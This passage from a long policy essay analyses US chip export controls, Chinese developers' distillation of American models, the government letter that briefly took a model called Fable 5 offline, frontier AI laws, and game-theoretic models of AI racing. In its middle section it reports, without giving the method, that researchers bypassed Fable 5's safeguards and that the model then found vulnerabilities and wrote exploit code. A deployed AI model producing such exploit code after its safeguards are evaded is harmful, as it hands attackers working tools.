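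This reply is a good answer to the claim that efficiency makes chip controls useless at the frontier. It is less reassuring to anyone worried about AI reaching a fixed level of danger, because a more efficient method lets developers with few chips reach that level sooner. Chatham House's other main point, that countries also compete on how widely they use AI, may be true but has little bearing on who can build the best model.

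### Copying from American models

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. It saves a developer much of the work of producing good training examples. A former Alibaba engineer said the appeal was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents on the use of US AI models to train Chinese ones (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In 2025, Alibaba's researchers used OpenAI models to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

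These documents establish that distillation is common, but most of their examples concern smaller models, so it remains unclear how much distillation contributed to the best Chinese models. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, and attributed them to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. That figure comes from a competitor and doesn't measure how much any model improved. Moonshot has said that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to its architecture.

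A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, listing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Nobody has published an experiment that would decide between these views, such as training the same large model with and without outputs from American models.

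Distillation is a limited way around the controls. It can't reproduce everything the stronger model can do, and it still takes chips. Someone else also has to build the stronger model first, so distillation helps a developer follow closely but not lead.

### The delays reported in November 2026

A week after the rental rule took effect, The Business Times published a Reuters report on two developers, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. All of the report's sources were anonymous.

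Two people said that Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November but hadn't done so. One of them blamed the delay partly on American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. That person said that Zhipu had hoped to finish by the end of the year, and that the new limits on computing could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many parameters and, Zhipu claims, performs like a model several times its size.

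Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so the next model would normally come in January 2027. A person familiar with its operations said Moonshot internally expects the six-month interval to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas computing. The person said capacity inside China couldn't make up the shortfall, and estimated that Kimi K4 would come out around the middle of 2027. Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its training compute and prefers foreign providers.

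A second person said the safeguards had slowed Moonshot too. Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to distill. It was also trying to rent more compute in Europe and planned to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors.

The delays that had already happened therefore look mostly like the result of safeguards. The chip rule was one week old and gave existing data centres 90 days to get a licence, so it can explain little of a missed November release. It accounts for the delays that people expect next, and Moonshot's longer interval depends on a complete loss of access, which BIS may not impose. Chan, who made a similar distinction in comments to VOA, expects safeguards to take effect sooner because they interfere with post-training for intermediate releases, while limits on rented compute would mainly hurt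 the big pretraining runs behind flagship models.

The American companies chose their safeguards against distillation themselves, and could have blocked it without any chip controls. If they relax those safeguards, some of the gap with foreign developers could close again even with the controls still in place.

Executives' public statements are better evidence about chips than the anonymous ones, because companies have little reason to give investors bad news that isn't true. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years.

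### Near-parity, and the gap that followed

A reader could reasonably have concluded from the scores in early 2026 that the controls had failed. *US vs China*, a collection of figures, cites Stanford's *AI Index 2026* for a gap of 2.7 percentage points between the top American and Chinese models, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. In June, Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, and Tang Jie of Zhipu replied that it "won't take that long".

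In February, Brookings argued for looser controls on the grounds that scaling had stopped producing breakthroughs and leading models had become hard to tell apart, so the controls shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market for little benefit. The claim about scaling has not held up. The frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 in August 2025 to 162.5 a year later, with no sign of a plateau. The argument about lost American sales still stands without that claim, but it has little bearing on who can reach the frontier.

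By late November, the best Chinese model was clearly behind several American ones. The rule on rented chips didn't cause this gap, because the developers had trained the models before it took effect. Anthropic's latest release, changes to the tests and stronger safeguards against distillation help explain the gap, and the faster growth of American compute may too.

Neither period isolates the effect of the controls. While the models were close, Chinese developers were renting and smuggling large amounts of American compute, so the controls had done little to cut off their access. The gap then widened while safeguards, tests and chip supply were changing. The next generation of models will be more informative, especially any that Chinese developers train entirely on domestic chips. Even Chinese state media no longer treat catching up as certain. An industry expert told Global Times that the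 gap "could persist for quite some time".

### How many Chinese developers there would be without controls

Anthropic says that without restrictions on US compute, China would have had everything it needed to match or beat American AI. China's output of models gives this claim some support. It produced 62 notable language models in 2025, against 104 in the United States and nine in third-placed South Korea, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026). No country other than the United States has as many teams as China that could use more chips.

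A reasonable guess is that if chips had been freely on sale since 2022, DeepSeek, Zhipu, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent would have joined Moonshot and Alibaba within six months of the frontier. One or two might have been level with the leaders. The six-month list for September 2026 would then include five or six Chinese developers instead of two. This is only a guess, but it suggests that the controls have reduced the number of Chinese developers near the frontier, though not to zero.

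Money is the main reason not to guess higher. American technology companies have spent more than $865 billion on AI infrastructure since 2022 and Chinese ones roughly $67 billion, according to Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?*. The firm warns that its Chinese figure may be too low, because state-backed telecoms companies do much of the building. The controls also lower the figure, because Chinese companies can't buy chips that suppliers aren't allowed to sell them. Still, Chan told Congress that Chinese start-ups have far less access to capital than their American peers, and selling them chips wouldn't change that.

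Beijing could also concentrate China's chips in fewer companies. China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents would have been enough for about four developers the size of xAI at the end of 2025, though much of this compute is slow, scattered or abroad, so in practice it would support fewer. But if the government forced companies to pool their chips, the controls might still leave China with one strong developer, and one rival is enough to make American companies afraid to slow down.

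### Entry elsewhere, and the cost of training

American companies can buy as many chips as they can pay for. xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, is already among the ten developers within a year of the frontier, as are Meta and Thinking Machines. A new, smaller model from Thinking Machines also matched a comparable Qwen model from Alibaba, scoring 20 on the Artificial Analysis index in November.

European companies can buy chips too, but few have built frontier models. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute. The EU and Britain together produced only eight notable language models in 2025, if "Europe" in MUFG's figures means the EU. The United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models, according to figures Dror Poleg compiled from Epoch AI's database.

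Cost keeps most of the world off the frontier even without BIS's export controls, and it may soon become a bigger barrier. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* shows that five large American companies' share of AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from companies like these, and the amount they use is growing faster than the world's total. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years. Investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so a newcomer would have to outbid these developers for chips or persuade somebody to build many more.

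Rising costs would probably keep the number of frontier developers small even if the United States dropped the controls, but those developers wouldn't necessarily all be American. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have profitable businesses that can pay for large training runs. The controls make the most difference to companies like these, which have the money and the engineers but can't buy the chips.

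## What one government can regulate when the developers are in its territory

If rising costs and the chip controls do keep all frontier developers in the United States, premise 4 is true only if the US government can hold them all to a common rule on speed. The rule would have to cover training and the use of models inside the company, because a developer barred from selling a new model can still use it to build the next one. So far, governments have mostly regulated the sale of models and outsiders' access to them.

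### Grounds for regulating a developer

A state has the most control within its own territory. Its officials can enter an office, order the engineers to stop work, or cut off a data centre's power, whoever owns the company.

A state can also regulate what its own companies and citizens do abroad, and punish them at home if they disobey. For example, the US chip rule of October 2022 barred Americans from supporting advanced chipmaking in China without a licence. Such rules are harder to enforce than rules on domestic activity because inspectors need the host country's permission to visit.

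A state with many customers can set conditions for selling to them. The European Union regulates frontier developers mainly in this way, since nearly all of these developers are based elsewhere. The conditions can include how a developer tests its models, but a developer that doesn't sell in the EU can ignore them.

Finally, a state may control something developers can't do without, as the United States does with advanced chips. This gives it some influence over training anywhere in the world. The influence weakens once the chips are delivered and ends if the developer finds another supplier.

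| Ground | Reaches training and internal use? | Reaches sale and outside access? | How a developer can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the firm, its people or its data centres | Yes | Yes | Move |
| Nationality of the firm or its people | Yes, even abroad | Yes | Change nationality, or work where inspectors can't go |
| Access to the market | Only as a condition of selling | Yes | Stay out of the market |
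| Control of an essential input | Yes, by limiting supply | Only by limiting the chips that run the model | Use stockpiles or another supplier |

The United States can regulate OpenAI or Anthropic on all four grounds. It can regulate a Chinese developer on only the last two, and access to the American market matters little to a company that earns its money in China.

### The letter that took Fable 5 offline

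On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Three days later, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off both.

The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* gives the letter's terms, based on a copy that Bloomberg had seen. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

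Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reported that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow bypass that exposed minor, already known flaws, and said that officials had presented their evidence only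 verbally.

Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June, Commerce let selected US organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to new models and a share of its compute for testing.

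The episode showed that the US government can act very quickly. A model available to hundreds of millions of people was offline within about seven hours of an "is-informed" letter from Commerce, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. Such letters require no public consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no review by other departments either, S&P Global (2026) reported. BIS had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

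Its legal basis was much less secure. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), published on Mondaq by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two grounds that Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, such as China and Russia. That regulation applies to only a few countries, so it is an odd basis for a ban that also covered Canadians.

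More fundamentally, letting people use a model may not count as exporting it. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the model stays on the developer's servers. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The government could reply that foreigners can copy a model through distillation, so giving them access amounts to releasing the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because, under existing rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

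Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor writing before the letter became public, was more favorable to the government, calling its authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. In his view, model weights (the trained parameters) clearly fit the export rules, and certain outputs, such as working attack code, arguably do. He thought it far from clear that ordinary use of a model does.

No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a US customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order annulled. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

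The government handled due process badly in this episode. The letter gave Anthropic no specific reason for the restriction and no standard to meet before Commerce would lift it. There was also reason to suspect a grudge, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so its concern went beyond Anthropic, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

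For premise 4, the letter's most important limit is that it governed who could use the models and left Anthropic free to train a successor. The ban on foreign employees could have slowed Anthropic's research, since many AI researchers in the United States are foreigners, but that would be a crude and uneven way to control speed. It would most affect whichever developer employed the most foreigners, and it might remove the people who knew how to fix the problem.

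The letter worked anyway, because Anthropic complied first and negotiated afterwards. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and could hardly risk a long fight. A government may therefore have more power in practice than a court would grant it. But a common rule has to bind every developer at once and last for months or years, and a company told to slow down for that long would have a much stronger reason to sue.

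### What the frontier AI laws require

California, New York, Illinois and the EU have passed laws aimed at the largest models. Most of these laws define such a model by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The table covers three of the laws.

| Law | Developers covered | Main duties | Can officials stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety plan, report on each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days | No. Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
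| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same large developers, if they develop, deploy or operate the model at least partly in New York | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours | No. Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU AI Act, with enforcement powers over these models since August 2026 | Those that offer a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Document the model, test it, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Yes, they can restrict or recall it in the EU. Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

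A model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would face the EU's extra duties but fall below both American thresholds.

New York's legislature first passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act, which banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments made after a deal with the governor removed that ban. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 of 2026 as transparency laws that Anthropic supported.

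As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have the state license private organisations to certify AI developers. A certified developer would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm from its models. Certification would be voluntary, so the bill would do little to restrain a developer determined to race.

These laws cover little of what developers do internally. SB 53 addresses this most directly by requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. The EU's powers depend on a model being on the European market, so they largely don't cover a company that keeps its best model for its own research in San Francisco. California came closer to regulating training in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have barred developers from training a model until they had a way to shut it down, but the governor vetoed the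 bill.

Amodei now wants the federal government to go further. Independent testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for cyber and biological risks, loss of control, and the ability to automate AI research. The government could block or reverse the release of dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described the plan in June as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. The plan mainly controls release. It would make racing less profitable, since developers couldn't count on selling the models they trained, but it wouldn't limit how fast anyone trains.

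### The dispute over federal pre-emption

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so many of the frontier developers are in one state's territory. Whether the state can regulate them depends on pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump tried to achieve something similar without Congress. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain broadband funds. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state AI laws where the two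 conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power.

The pressure had some effect before any court ruled. The Justice Department and Musk's xAI had sued over Colorado's broad AI law, and in May the state replaced it with a weaker one.

In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a bill in Congress that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).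 SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly deal with these areas. A state limit on training speed falls outside them, though a court might still find that it conflicted with the federal scheme.

Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a different version. The federal law would now set a minimum standard, so states could keep stricter rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the rewrite would also impose disclosure and audit rules on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop the next AI with little human work. These rules would cover work inside the laboratory, which most existing law does not regulate. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

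At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, called for one national standard, arguing that conflicting state rules are hardest on small companies. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to any three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Schruers's argument is weak against these laws, because almost no small company trains at 10²⁶ operations, though it is stronger against rules that cover every AI product.

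As of early December, Congress had passed no pre-emption statute, so the state laws stand.

### Four cases

The United States has clear jurisdiction over a US laboratory that trains its models in Texas. Congress could require a licence for large training runs or cap their size. It has done neither, and no federal law in force expressly lets an agency stop a training run because the resulting model might be dangerous. In this case, premise 4 is true only if it refers to what the government could do, rather than what it has prepared to do.

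If the same laboratory trains in Abu Dhabi, Washington can still give orders to the company and its American managers, and it decides whether the chips go there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November rule restored licence requirements for several groups of countries, including the group that contains the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The exemption for American users applies to the five newly added countries, such as Malaysia, so a laboratory that wanted to train in the Gulf would still need a licence. BIS could in principle attach conditions on inspection or the size of training runs. But the host government controls the site and the electricity, and in a dispute it might refuse to let the Americans shut the data centre down.

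A developer that dislikes American rules could also move its headquarters. The chip controls make this harder wherever a licence is necessary, which may be one of their more useful effects for domestic regulation. They don't stop a move to Britain or Japan, where US companies can generally ship chips without a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries, but it is no longer in effect. Staff, investors and American customers would still give most companies reasons to stay in the United States. A mild rule is unlikely to make any developer leave, though a pause of several years might.

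A Chinese company that rents American chips in Malaysia is a harder case, because the US government can act only through whoever supplies or owns the chips. The November rule does this by requiring a licence above roughly 750 H100s. A training run the size of GPT-4's would take about two years on that many chips. A Chinese company could still rent smaller numbers of chips in several unconnected data centres, which would help more with research and serving customers than with a single large training run.

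To enforce the rule, BIS expects chip suppliers to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers' ownership. If a data centre won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before shipping the chips, according to National Law Review. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) adds that Commerce may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. These measures could make training slower and more expensive for the Chinese company, but they don't let Washington control how the company tests its models or whether it publishes them.

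Finally, someone in Ohio might download GLM-5.2 and run it on their own machines. Both the person and the machines are in the US, so officials can prosecute any crime committed with the model. They could also forbid US companies to host it, but they can't recall copies that people already have. The state frontier laws don't help, because they impose duties on whoever trained the model, and its developer, Zhipu, is in China.

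Open models also limit what an order to an American developer can achieve. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found according to Amazon's report, and produced the same demonstration of an attack. Its developer, Moonshot, usually publishes its models' weights. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the report, and the flaws were easy enough that finding them reveals little about Mythos 5's full abilities. Still, on this evidence, taking Fable 5 offline did not keep that capability from anyone.

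The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as shipments that officials can track by serial number. This is true of published weights. The argument is less persuasive for closed models, because they run on servers that their developer and its partners control. Anthropic, for example, could shut off Fable 5 in an evening.

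### The power to regulate and the will to use it

The administration has shown that it will interfere with a model's release. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the administration's AI policy had "fundamentally changed" after an earlier Mythos model showed how good AI had become at hacking. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers can give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. The scheme is voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part.

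The administration has shown no willingness to slow development. The Treasury has ruled out a pause, and the White House accord that AI companies signed in September is voluntary. The administration has also opposed mild rules from its own party. Fiefia's bill in Utah would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents, but it would not have slowed anyone's training. The White House called it "unfixable" in February (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026), and it died in the state senate.

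A government can be quick to withdraw a model it considers a weapon and still refuse to limit how fast companies build the next one. Someone who supports chip controls because the controls put frontier developers under one government's jurisdiction is betting that this government, or a later one, will decide to limit that pace.

The new Congress slightly improves the odds of a binding limit on speed. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for federal authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, and more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety. But Democrats will be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Until January 2029, such a limit probably needs Trump's consent or a shock large enough to win over many Republicans.

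### One government as a single point of failure

If the US government regulates every frontier developer, one bad decision affects them all. The government might be careless, be too easily swayed by the companies it regulates, or use safety powers against its critics. Having developers in several jurisdictions would give some protection, because a laboratory closed for political reasons in one country could continue in another, and a cautious government could show the others that regulation works.

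Supporters of concentration can reply that a common rule needs every government with a frontier developer to agree. If each government had an independent 50% chance of adopting a good rule, one would adopt it half the time, but two would both adopt it only a quarter of the time. Real governments influence each other, so the drop would be smaller. The argument still holds, because the most permissive government determines how fast everyone else moves. Even with all the developers in one country, the EU can still act as a second regulator by refusing dangerous products in its own market.

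This is a good reply to the worry that government will be careless, but a much weaker one to the worry that it will abuse its power. In June 2026, the US government used a private letter to decide which organisations could use the world's most capable model. A government with that power over every frontier developer could keep the best models for itself or punish a company that criticised it. Amodei's proposal calls for safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". A statute with published standards and a right of appeal would help, and the Fable 5 case suggests that Congress should write it before giving any agency authority over training.

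### Belfield's chip agreement

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) proposes using access to chips to get companies, and then countries, to accept regulation. A developer would have to notify its government before a large training run and, as the risks grew, submit a risk assessment and perhaps wait for approval. A company that refused couldn't accumulate the chips it needed.

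Regulators would have to detect secret training. Belfield suggests, among other measures, that auditors send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditors learn nothing about what it is computing. This plan would apply directly to training, which almost no current law does.

The same condition would then apply to countries. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would check each country's rules. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", countries without certified rules couldn't import advanced chips. Suppliers would give every chip an identity number and enter it in a registry, and inspectors would carry out random audits. Belfield thinks the supply chain is concentrated enough to make this possible, since many steps involve only one to three companies. He thinks building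 these institutions could take years or decades.

Today's controls exclude Chinese companies because they are Chinese, no matter how carefully they work. Under Belfield's plan, China could qualify for chips by regulating its developers and accepting inspection. Unlike current US policy, this would give the Chinese government a reason to slow its own companies. A common rule would also no longer depend on keeping every frontier developer in one country.

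The plan has become harder to carry out since 2024. The US government would have to accept binding rules for American companies before it could demand them from others, and the federal reporting requirements that Belfield wanted to build on no longer exist. China now makes many of its own chips, and its government has already been willing to hold up American ones. American chips are still much better, so the offer would be worth something to Chinese developers, but it will be worth less each year that Huawei and its suppliers improve faster than Nvidia.

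## Whether fewer competitors take fewer risks

Without a common rule, the pace of AI development depends on what the frontier firms choose to do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. It isn't obvious how much this competitive pressure weakens as the number of firms falls.

Researchers have studied this question with game theory, usually by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm would gain by changing only its own. In the three models that deal most directly with the number of competitors, fewer competitors usually means less risk, but the reasons and exceptions differ from model to model.

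### A race that the highest score wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models n firms trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each firm's capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, represents its talent and resources. Each firm also chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a firm down, so its score is c − s. The firm with the highest score builds the AI. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

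If the AI works, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between firms. A disaster gives everyone 0. When e is 0, a firm doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it works, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the firm as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of e = 0.4, where a firm considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster. If the winner takes the whole market, e is high even between firms whose managers are friends.

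The simplest case is one where no firm knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose all firms have the same safety level s, and one of them considers lowering its own by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to the firm, so it gains εse/μ.
- It is more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, and it had a one in n chance of winning anyway. This costs it ε/n.

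Firms stop cutting safety at s = μ/(en), where the gain equals the loss. The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is larger than en.

The number of firms matters here because a firm with many rivals probably won't win, so its carelessness probably won't do any harm. But a small cut in safety still improves its chances as much as it would with fewer rivals. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the probability of disaster is 50% for two firms, 67% for three and 80% for five. The risk depends on enmity (e) and the number of firms (n) only through their product, so halving either reduces it by the same amount.

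Armstrong and colleagues also solved the race for firms that know only their own capability, and for firms that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when e is 0.5:

| What each firm knows | μ = 1, two firms | μ = 1, five firms | μ = 5, two firms | μ = 5, five firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
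| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When μ is high, talent and resources decide the race and cutting corners helps little, so risk is lower throughout. Adding firms usually raises the risk and can lower it only in the second row, where each firm knows only its own capability. These firms cut corners only if they are weak, and the best of five firms is less likely to be weak than the best of two. At this level of enmity, going from two firms to five lowers the risk once μ is above about 3.8.

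In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought the first row was close to reality, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers can try each other's products and compare test scores, but they keep unreleased models secret. The current situation is probably between the second and third rows, so the exception may sometimes apply.

Bova and colleagues used the model to study a "windfall clause", which could reduce enmity without removing any firms. Firms promise to donate a share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. The losers lose less because part of the money goes to things they also value. If the winner donates half, and firms consider the donation 20% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls by 44%. With two firms that know nobody's capability, and μ and e both at 1, the probability of disaster would fall from 50% to 10%. However, firms would have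 to trust the winner to pay, and a winner with a very powerful AI might be able to ignore the courts.

The model's main weakness is that the level of risk depends on μ, which nobody can measure. It also assumes that all safety work slows a developer down, although some safety work makes a product better. In the model, only the winner's precautions affect the risk, so a careless firm in second place does no harm. Someone who thinks a developer a year behind could still build something dangerous should give less weight to the model's results.

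### The same resources split among more firms

In that model, a firm's resources stay the same when a rival leaves, but a rival's departure may free chips for the others. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) allows for this by treating resources as scarce and having each firm divide its own between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Safety lowers the probability of "doom", an existential catastrophe, but delays AGI.

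If more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger part of the total into speed. AGI then comes sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

The firms may even race to build AGI when they expect it to hurt them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that successful AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the losers, and that doom is worth −100 to every firm. If the probability of doom is 40%, the expected value of AGI to the winner is 60 − 40 = 20. If it is 60%, the expected value is 40 − 60 = −20, and every firm would prefer that nobody built it. But a firm that lets an equally careless rival win can expect −60, so if it thinks somebody will build AGI anyway, it does better by trying to win.

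Adding firms reduces safety, which lowers the winner's expected payoff. The "critical market size" is the number of firms at which that payoff reaches zero. Below that size, firms expect to gain from building AGI, and above it they race even though they expect to lose. Bueno de Mesquita suggests, in an account from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where he and Dziuda work, that this helps explain why some AI executives call for regulation while investing billions in going faster. His reasoning is that a rule for the whole industry would reduce the pressure on each of them.

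Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes doom, if AGI arrives, less likely below the critical size and more likely above it. A plausible explanation is that firms' attitude to waiting changes at the same point. Firms that expect to gain from AGI are impatient, which is one reason they spend on speed. Extra resources shorten the wait, so impatience matters less and the firms can put more into safety. Firms that expect to lose from AGI welcome delay, which restrains their spending on speed. Extra resources shorten the delay and so weaken that restraint.

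Chip controls could remove rivals and leave more chips for the firms that remain. If a Chinese firm drops out and American firms get all its chips, fewer firms share the same number of chips, so the risk falls whatever the critical size is. If nobody makes those chips, or they go to other uses, the risk should still fall, because firms with fewer rivals put a smaller share of their resources into speed.

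The effect is less certain if the controls give American firms more chips without removing any competitors. This is closer to what has happened so far, since Moonshot and Alibaba were still within six months of the frontier in September 2026. In that case, AGI would probably come sooner, and it would be safer only if the industry is below the critical size. That size depends on how valuable the prize is, how bad doom would be and how well safety spending works, so nobody knows whether it is three firms or thirty.

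Dziuda suggests that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so they can pursue both safety and new capabilities. This is the closest of the academic proposals here to the case for concentration. Chip controls implement only part of this proposal because they don't limit the number of American firms.

### The hurdle for one more month of delay

The economist Gan (2026) modeled the race numerically in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. His model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm chooses how much of its compute to devote to research into more capable models. This research shortens the period, but it can also raise the risk of a catastrophe in which people lose control of AI.

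Gan adds up the danger over the whole period as a cumulative hazard, H, so that the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). A month of delay lowers H because the firm knows more about safety when it reaches each later level of capability, but it also raises H because the firm spends longer with a dangerous model in use. The net fall in H from one more month of delay is the "value of a month", V. For example, if H is 1.39, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If every firm then delays by a month and V is 8.3% (0.083), the probability falls to about 73%.

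A firm accepts one more month of delay only if V is at least as high as its hurdle:

hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)Π / (Π + NB)

- N is the number of firms.
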